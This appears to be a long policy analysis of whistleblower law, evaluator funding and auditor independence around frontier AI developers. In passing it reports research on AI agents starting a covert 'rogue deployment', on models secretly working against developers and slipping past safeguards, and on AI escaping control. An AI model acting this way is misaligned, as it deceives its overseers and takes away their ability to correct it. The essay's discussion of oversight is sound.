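Two laws and one proposed law matter most to an employee of a frontier developer. California's SB 53 added a whistleblower section to the state's labour code (reproduced on FindLaw). The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered violations of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply nationwide.

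| | SB 53 (California) | EU directive | US bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, unaddressed dangers to the public, or weak security around advanced AI |
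| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, or managers | The employer or authorities, and the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |
| Legal costs | The court may make the company pay if the employee wins | Mostly left to national law | The company pays if the employee wins |

California's SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for a protected report, or using a contract to prevent one. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" the report, so she can still be protected if she makes an honest mistake. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee. The definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report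 violations of SB 53, but they have no clear protection for reporting a danger when no rule has been broken.

Contractors have neither protection, although companies often hire them to test models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered them, but amendments removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that critics complained late changes had left too few people eligible.

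The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or an AI escaping control. The two employees who warned OpenAI about poor monitoring would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the poor monitoring could lead to harm on that scale. They would have had a simpler case if it also violated the company's published safety framework, because any employee may report such a violation to the authorities.

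SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists, the public or outside evaluators. If OpenAI did fire the three researchers for what they told METR or Greenblatt, this section of the law would probably not protect those conversations, however serious the danger they discussed. Complaints to their own managers would be more likely to qualify.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell directors and officers about reports every quarter, leaving out any director or officer whom the report accuses. The Institute for Law and AI warns that a company could probably identify the author of an anonymous report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

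In court, the employee must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden on the company helps employees a great deal, because the company holds most of the records about why it fired someone. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

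The threat of a fine adds little deterrence. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it takes in $10,000 in about ten minutes.

**European Union.** The EU directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. This matters in AI because both members of a couple often work in the industry, as the Institute for Law and AI notes about the San Francisco area. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and suffered harm, the employer has to justify what it did.

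The directive's main weakness for AI safety is that it protects only reports about breaches of the rules, or about conduct that defeats their purpose. It may therefore not protect someone who reports a new danger that the AI Act doesn't address. National law decides most questions about legal costs. Member states must offer legal aid in criminal and cross-border civil cases, under existing EU rules, and may offer other financial help. An engineer employed in California would also have to persuade a court that a European country's law covered her job.

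US Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

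Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration. The bill would not clearly protect someone who went to the press.

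It might not protect unpaid evaluators either. It defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, and METR refuses payment for its independent assessments. An evaluator who lost access after reporting a danger to a regulator would have to argue that free API credits counted as pay. Refusing a fee makes METR more independent, but it could leave its staff with less legal protection than a paid contractor.

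As of June 2026, Congress had taken no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it, according to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. If Congress does not pass the original bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

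### What a reward would have to cover

All three sets of rules are meant to restore what an employee loses by speaking up, but none pays her for the risk. By contrast, Congress has since 2010 required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, to reward people whose original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The reward is 10% to 30% of the money collected, and is funded by penalties on wrongdoers rather than by taxpayers. By the autumn of 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion, including $279 million to one person.

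The same percentages would produce much smaller rewards under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis, which would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. If California also copied the SEC's requirement that penalties exceed $1 million, exposing a single violation would earn no reward.

Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. A reward of 30% of the penalties would match that only if a company paid the maximum fine for seven separate violations, and a 10% reward would require twenty. The legislature had originally considered a maximum of $10 million, which would have made the reward for a single violation $1 million to $3 million. When lawmakers cut the penalty, they also ruled out rewards large enough to matter to a well-paid engineer.

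The reward is also uncertain. The engineer with $2 million at stake and a 25% chance of being fired loses $500,000 on average. If her report has a 50% chance of leading to the maximum fine, a reward of 30% of the fine is worth $150,000 on average, which leaves her $350,000 worse off. In the inspection game, someone guided only by money never reports when the cost of reporting is higher than the reward. SB 53 therefore relies on people who care about more than money or who have already decided to leave.

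An employee of an AI company may sometimes qualify for the SEC's whistleblower reward programme, because lying to investors about safety could be securities fraud. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment agreements, partly because the agreements allegedly required staff to give up such rewards. But this route depends on harm to investors, and a company may endanger the public without misleading any investor.

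### Do employees find what auditors miss?

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17%, as many as auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%) combined, even though detecting fraud was part of the auditors' and the SEC's job.

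Among the whistleblowers whose names were public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. These are the employees' own accounts, and people who suffered retaliation may be more likely to become publicly known.

Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. The False Claims Act, an American law, lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. Such lawsuits are common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap, but a gap this large is hard to explain if rewards have no effect.

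Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested this more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which federal appeals courts had interpreted more generously in some parts of the country than in others. Where whistleblowers could expect more money, they filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted people with worthless claims, both shares would probably have fallen.

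Both studies concern fraud, which usually breaks a law and involves money that can be recovered. A safety researcher may have only a well-founded fear about what a model could do next year. Dyck and colleagues' work supports the claim that insiders notice things auditors miss, but a reward set as a percentage of the fine would pay nothing for a warning about something legal, because there would be no fine.

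### False reports, leaked secrets and lost trust

Employers have long objected that rewards attract false reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Sorting through tips costs a regulator money, and California would need AI specialists to do it well. Still, a regulator can easily recognise two prolific senders, and people are paid only if their tips lead to a successful case. A false report can do more damage at an AI company, where it might delay an important release. This is a reason to require reasonable belief, as SB 53 does, and to investigate before announcing anything.

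A more serious concern is that reports can reveal secrets, since an employee who reports weak security may have to describe exactly how a thief could steal a model. Sending the report to a government office limits who sees it, but the Institute for Law and AI notes that SB 53 does not require the state's external channels to be confidential. A regulator that wants such reports will have to pay for secure systems and trained staff, much as METR had to after its security breach.

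OpenAI defended the three firings by saying it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust". Researchers who suspect each other of collecting evidence may well stop sharing doubts. Rewards could make this worse by tempting an employee to let a small problem grow until it justifies a bigger fine. The SEC tries to prevent both problems. It can reduce a reward if the employee delayed unreasonably, and increase it if she used the company's own reporting system. If she goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, it treats her as having reported on the earlier date.

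Trust can also fail because a company ignores warnings. If executives had acted on the two employees' concerns about monitoring, nobody would have needed to tell Congress. An external channel gives managers a reason to take an internal report seriously, because they know the employee may take it outside the company next.

### Who pays for advice and legal defence

Most legal help for whistleblowers becomes affordable only after they win. Under SB 53, an employee has to pay her lawyer herself or find one who will wait to be paid, and she gets nothing back if she loses. Lawyers who work for a share of the reward have little reason to take her case. A third of a $300,000 reward is $100,000, which might not cover the cost of a hard case against a company that can spend far more on lawyers.

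Employees therefore rely on donated help. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter for free. Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article on Congress, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps insiders at AI companies before they decide whether to report anything. Its Third Opinion service lets employees question independent experts without revealing confidential information. An engineer who suspects that a test was inadequate can learn whether specialists agree, which may help her decide whether reporting it is worth the risk.

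Psst.org, another nonprofit, lets workers in technology and other industries deposit information in an encrypted "digital safe". Psst.org then looks for other depositors with similar concerns, so that several employees can come forward together. This reduces the danger to each of them, because a company can dismiss one critic as a troublemaker more easily than it can dismiss five.

Both organisations depend on donations, and advice costs less than the other help whistleblowers need. If defending an employee against retaliation costs $200,000, ten cases would cost $2 million. A legal fund could recover some of this, because SB 53 lets courts order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. If five of the ten employees won and the courts awarded their full fees, donors would have to replace $1 million. The fund would still need the whole $2 million at the start, and lawsuits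 can take years.

The employer may also try to learn who has been asking for advice. OpenAI's subpoena to the Midas Project covered its conversations with former employees, and a support organisation could receive a similar demand. Communications with a lawyer have strong legal protection, but those with a technical expert or a campaigner generally have much less. An employee is therefore safest talking to a lawyer first, so somebody must pay for lawyers before there is a case.

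## Evaluators funded by philanthropy

METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits behind the Hugging Face investigation, get most of their funding from donations, as do the groups that advise whistleblowers. Most donors don't sell a product that depends on a favorable report. But a few donors supply much of the field's money, and some have large stakes in AI companies.

### METR's donors and its rule on company money

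METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it from donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to tax records republished by the news organisation ProPublica in *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR's first very large gift came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organiser. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for a collaboration involving METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, roughly two years of spending at the 2024 rate.

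Other donors that METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also contributed. METR gets a small part of its income from the European AI Office, which pays it for technical advice.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also declines any donation made "by or at the direction of" a frontier company's employees. Its policy on employee donations used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote on a forum that it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

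The stricter rule is likely to cost METR more in forgone donations over time. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and METR cannot take any of it from them while they work there. The rule does not cover investors. METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helps finance. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box.

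METR also accepts API credits from AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that an evaluator that takes millions of dollars' worth of credits is not financially independent, because credits are the main thing these companies sell. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about 5% of what METR spent in 2024, so ten such investigations a year would bring the share to nearly half. Credits still give a company less leverage than cash would, because METR can't pay salaries with them. If a company withdrew its credits, METR would have to stop testing that company's models, but its staff would keep their jobs.

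### Redwood's missing revenue

Redwood's tax filings seem at first to show a collapse. These are the figures in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

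*Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the drop from $10 million to $22,060 as a sign of how fragile the field is, without identifying its cause. The timing of grants explains the drop better than a loss of support does. An American nonprofit normally records an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the donor commits the money, even if it will spend the money over several years, so Redwood could report $13.9 million in revenue in 2021 and spend only $2.3 million.

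Redwood's main known donor in those years was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021 and another $10.7 million in August 2022, meant to last 18 months, until about February 2024. It added $5.3 million in 2023. These grants come to $25.4 million, or about 72% of the contributions Redwood reported from 2021 to 2023, assuming Redwood recorded every grant in those years. Redwood began 2024 with $8.3 million in net assets, nearly three years' worth of spending at that year's rate, so it had little need for a new grant.

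The donor also resumed its funding, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant would last twelve years at Redwood's 2024 rate of spending and less than three at its 2023 rate.

The filings don't name donors or explain the gap. Redwood's contributions totalled only $9,659 in 2024, so its smaller donors gave almost nothing either. Its spending also fell by three quarters. Redwood may have cut spending because it expected less money. It may also have handed over part of its operation, since in 2022 it employed the head of operations for Constellation, a shared research centre where METR also works.

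### One dominant donor

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for donors, calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder of AI safety "by far", although AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding in the field. That category is much wider than evaluation and includes research that does not monitor any company. The figure is also doubtful, because the article later gives $336 million as the total Coefficient Giving has distributed to all causes since 2011. Such a low total is hard to believe, since the article also reports that the organisation expected to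 give away around $1 billion in 2026 alone.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is a better guide to evaluators in particular. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards from frontier developers, 519 in all, and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 for outsiders, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and in some cases a developer had funded an evaluator it used.

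The researchers then asked whether the funding was more concentrated than chance would produce. Some concentration arises even at random, just as some numbers come up more often than others in ten rolls of a die. The actual funding was significantly more concentrated than that, and came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

Chance is a weak baseline, because a foundation with billions of dollars and an interest in AI will naturally fund more evaluators than a small one. The researchers also caution that their map shows only what evaluators and funders choose to disclose. A study of system cards misses work that never appears in one, such as the Hugging Face investigation or a watchdog's scorecard, and it gives a week of testing the same weight as a year if each counts as one evaluation. The finding that outsiders do a minority of the published testing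 is therefore better supported than any conclusion about who pays for independent monitoring as a whole.

A dominant donor can shape the field by deciding which evaluators exist, without ever asking for a particular result. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, by May 2026 Coefficient Giving was looking for gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, and it expected a single new employee to direct more than $30 million in the first year. METR studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, a danger that many of the field's donors take very seriously. An evaluator that wanted to study wrongful loan refusals would need different donors. The European AI Office also pays METR for advice on losing control of AI, so interest in the subject extends beyond philanthropists.

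### Shares, marriages and job moves

Critics of these evaluators point to several kinds of ties with the companies, including Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on Redwood's board from at least 2021 until November 2023, while Open Philanthropy was giving Redwood millions of dollars. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced any grant.

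Coefficient Giving's main donors are also investors in Anthropic, as Gyges notes. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, put Good Ventures' holding at more than $7.7 billion, an unconfirmed figure. If it is roughly right, a critical report that took 1% off Anthropic's share price would cost the foundation about $77 million, over nine times what METR spent in 2024. The loss would reduce the money available for the foundation's future grants, including those to evaluators, but not Moskovitz's personal fortune.

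Future giving may depend even more on AI shares. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since gone public. Most of the money would go to other causes, but Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

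People also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. In September 2026 Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had just left to join METR, and that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and at the donor group Longview Philanthropy before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight.

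Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details of a staff member's conflicts. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that their investors had funded the charities that set up the inspectors. His argument doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly, because oversight has to persuade the public, and an arrangement that looks compromised may fail to do that even if every report is honest.

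Much of the political criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of its followers consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and its donors helped build the field of AI safety. Some White House officials and AI executives told Axios that the existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. Their opinion matters because the administration wants the industry to police itself, and several groups are competing to become its accepted evaluators.

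Bass calls for a congressional investigation and claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no money from Anthropic and does not list Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its donors. The links that exist are indirect. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Gyges says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving financed. He suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits he cannot prove it. If he is right about the sum, it would cover more than a year of METR's spending at its 2024 rate.

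Another problem with Bass's theory is that no METR finding could count against it. He argues that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic, and that frightening claims about AI help Anthropic by creating hype. A reassuring report would then be evidence that METR was protecting Anthropic, and an alarming one would be evidence that it was advertising for Anthropic. The more careful critics ask for something METR could do. Gyges, for instance, suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

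### What the evaluators can say in reply

METR's first safeguard against pressure from companies is to charge them nothing. This removes the most direct pressure, the hope of another paid contract. METR still needs companies to give it access, and the Hugging Face investigators admitted that this need had affected their drafting.

Evaluators can also disclose their ties to AI companies and the limits on what they can publish. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Constellation hosts some of those employees. Its November assessment of Anthropic opened with a notice about the company's heavy redactions and included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But a reader who knows that an investigator has friends at the company still doesn't know how much to discount the report.

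AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to testing its models. Brundage and colleagues support the point about size, listing specialists such as Apollo Research, which mostly tests for deception, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and Transluce, which concentrates on methods for examining a model's internals. Excluding one such organisation because of its donors or its staff's friendships could remove much of the outside expertise on a type of risk.

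These ties exist because the field is small, but they can still do harm. Accounting firms handle such conflicts person by person. Gyges points out that a firm would consider an accountant conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people under audit. METR could likewise keep a conflicted employee off an assessment and give it to a colleague, but having only about 35 employees limits how often it can do this. The Hugging Face team had just three members, so it had even fewer people to reassign.

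The best evidence of METR's independence is that it publishes findings unwelcome to the companies it evaluates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion of its *Frontier Risk Report*, that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. SaferAI has similarly lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, although its main donor is Tallinn and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. It still ranks Anthropic first.

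These examples rule out crude bias, but not subtler kinds. The *Frontier Risk Report* embarrassed all four companies, so none of them lost customers to the others because of it. A harder test of bias would be a finding that made one company delay a valuable product while its rivals carried on.

### Why project grants suit single studies

A donor who funds a study knows its question, budget and deadline in advance, and expects a report at the end. Adan and colleagues found that such grants can support very independent work. One of the twelve African projects they studied, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for its own computing and reached the highest level of independence in the sample. The grant helped because, unlike API credits, it could not be withdrawn during the project.

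Monitoring has no natural end date. A developer may release a new model a month after the grant runs out, and someone who remembers what went wrong in the last round has to repeat the tests. All twelve African projects relied on time-limited resources. None documented having all three things that Adan and colleagues consider necessary for continuing work: dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. One project got its computing from five short-term sources, each with its own application. Twelve projects from one continent are weak evidence about an American evaluator with millions of dollars, but that evaluator also has to do open-ended work on fixed grants.

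Short grants also make hiring harder. Barnes wrote that METR's growth depended on recruiting excellent researchers, and that fundraising limited recruitment because AI companies were offering "skyrocketing" pay. METR's best-paid employee in 2024 earned about $244,000. Someone who could earn far more at a developer has to accept the lower salary and, if the grant lasts only a year, the risk of losing that salary when the grant ends.

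The weakest applicants bear most of this risk. In May 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, published an account of what went wrong there. He described the market for grants as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, and he had lived on his savings through six-month grant cycles without hearing anything.

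A donor could solve the problem with an endowment, a fund that an evaluator invests and lives on indefinitely. If METR withdrew 4% a year, it would need about $206 million to cover its 2024 level of spending, roughly a fifth of what Coefficient Giving expected to give away in 2026. An endowed evaluator would no longer have to please its donors, but nobody could cut its budget if it grew lazy, and a collapse in its investments would still hurt it. Grants of three to five years, renewed well before they expire, would preserve some discipline and still let an evaluator hire.

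### When a large donor leaves

The field has already lost one large donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The collapse ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and left the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

How long an evaluator survives such a loss depends on its savings and on how many donors remain. If an evaluator spends $8 million a year, has $5 million in reserve and loses a donor who provides 70% of its income, it runs short by $5.6 million a year and has less than eleven months to find a replacement or lay off staff. If it instead loses one of five equal donors, the same reserve lasts about three years. METR ended 2024 with net assets equal to eight months of spending. Redwood depended more on a single donor but had more than two years' worth, so it was better prepared for a drop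 in income.

Having several donors helps less if they all got rich in the same way. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the frontier companies' valuations or revenues are to fall by about 80% within two years. One commenter on a draft reported that the AI model Claude put the chance at 10%, but said they would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth in AI. If a crash halved the gifts of all five donors in the example, the evaluator would have fifteen months left. Another commenter suggested this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That seems too relaxed, because companies short of money would still be running the models they had already built, and might well cut their safety teams first.

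Epoch AI, a respected nonprofit that measures AI progress and builds tests of AI models, depends heavily on one donor. The amounts on its *Funders* page add up to about $50.1 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96%. Coefficient Giving's largest grant, $22.7 million, arrived in October 2026. The other donors with listed amounts gave $2.2 million in total. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that this will give it more money when its work matters most. A crash in those shares could reduce its savings and its main donor's wealth at the same time.

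If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Epoch AI, Epoch would have to shrink or earn more from customers. It has already done work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. It insists on full editorial independence over anything it publishes, but it would find a valuable contract harder to refuse if donations no longer covered its salaries.

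## Auditors hired by the companies they audit

AI developers could easily afford the checks that donors now pay for, and six companies have promised to buy some. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls worked. A board committee would review the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

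The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes this wording from the White House.

### What the pledge leaves open

It is unclear what the auditors are supposed to do. Rugaber and colleagues describe the job as assessing a company's internal controls, while The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The December wording suggests continuing work on the models themselves. These jobs need different expertise. An accountant could check whether staff had followed a written procedure for approving a new model, but detecting deceptive behavior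 in the model would take a specialist.

The companies must hire auditors by December 31 but have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. An auditor hired in December may therefore agree to check controls against standards that don't exist yet. The company will write those standards and may well ask its new auditor for advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm that helped design the controls under review may not be objective about them. Avani Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she gains from strict rules about who may do them, but accountants have long had the same worry.

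Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31. If the controls have only just come into force, the committee will have little to review.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no deadline for the audit itself. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the first report in 2028 and still have kept its promise. The reported terms don't require it to publish the report. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord also doesn't define "independent". Desai concludes that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

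The pledge may become stronger. The accord allows for its steps to become law later, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start.

### The assessors at OpenAI

By early December, OpenAI appeared to be the only signatory that had named outside assessors under the accord, though Anthropic had separately given a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations on November 16, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Their tasks differ:

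- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
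- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems during training.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI could make another offer, so Goodfire may stand to gain much more than a fee by staying on good terms with OpenAI.

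METR refuses fees, so a company can choose it as an assessor without paying it. The company's power to choose its assessor can still affect the findings.

### Europe's requirement and its exception

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about outside testing. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

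Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

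The exception is reasonable, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a bad test may be worse than none. But the developer sets the terms that evaluators accept or refuse. Suppose five evaluators are qualified, and the developer offers a low fee, strict secrecy and one week of testing. If each has a 70% chance of refusing, there is a 17% chance that all five refuse and the developer can proceed without them. If better terms reduce each evaluator's chance of refusing to 30%, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 0.2%. A regulator would therefore need to see what a developer offered as well as how long it searched.

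### How a client can shape the findings

Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. This can bias the findings even if every auditor is honest.

Suppose a company has a weakness in its safeguards, and five qualified auditors each have a 60% chance of considering it serious. If someone else picks the auditor at random, there is a 60% chance that the auditor will report the weakness as serious. If the company asks all five for their views and hires the most lenient one, that auditor will report it as serious only if all five consider it serious. The chance of that is about 8% (0.6^5), assuming the auditors form their opinions independently. If they all think alike, the company gains less by choosing among them, but the others are then unlikely to notice what one auditor misses.

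Once hired, the auditor has to consider whether the company will hire it again. An accounting firm with a thousand clients can afford to lose one, but an auditor of frontier developers has only a few possible clients. If it has three equal contracts and loses one over a harsh report, it loses a third of its income, and the other two clients may read the report and leave too. Concern for its reputation should make the auditor wary of being too lenient, but it could lose the contract within months, while a disaster that exposes a lenient report might be years away or never happen.

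The company can also limit what the auditor examines. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests properly and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover four kinds of risk: criminals misusing a model, the model behaving in unintended ways, thieves stealing it or its users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's pilot mainly covers unintended behaviour. That is a sensible place to start after the attack on Hugging Face, but four good reports on it would reveal little about how well OpenAI protects its models from theft.

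Finally, the company controls what the auditor may see and repeat. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), like Mowshowitz, found OpenAI's pilot more restrictive than Sam Altman's pledge. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

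In return, Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the arrangement. These rights are valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing. But if an employee describes a problem that left no written trace, the public may never learn what it was.

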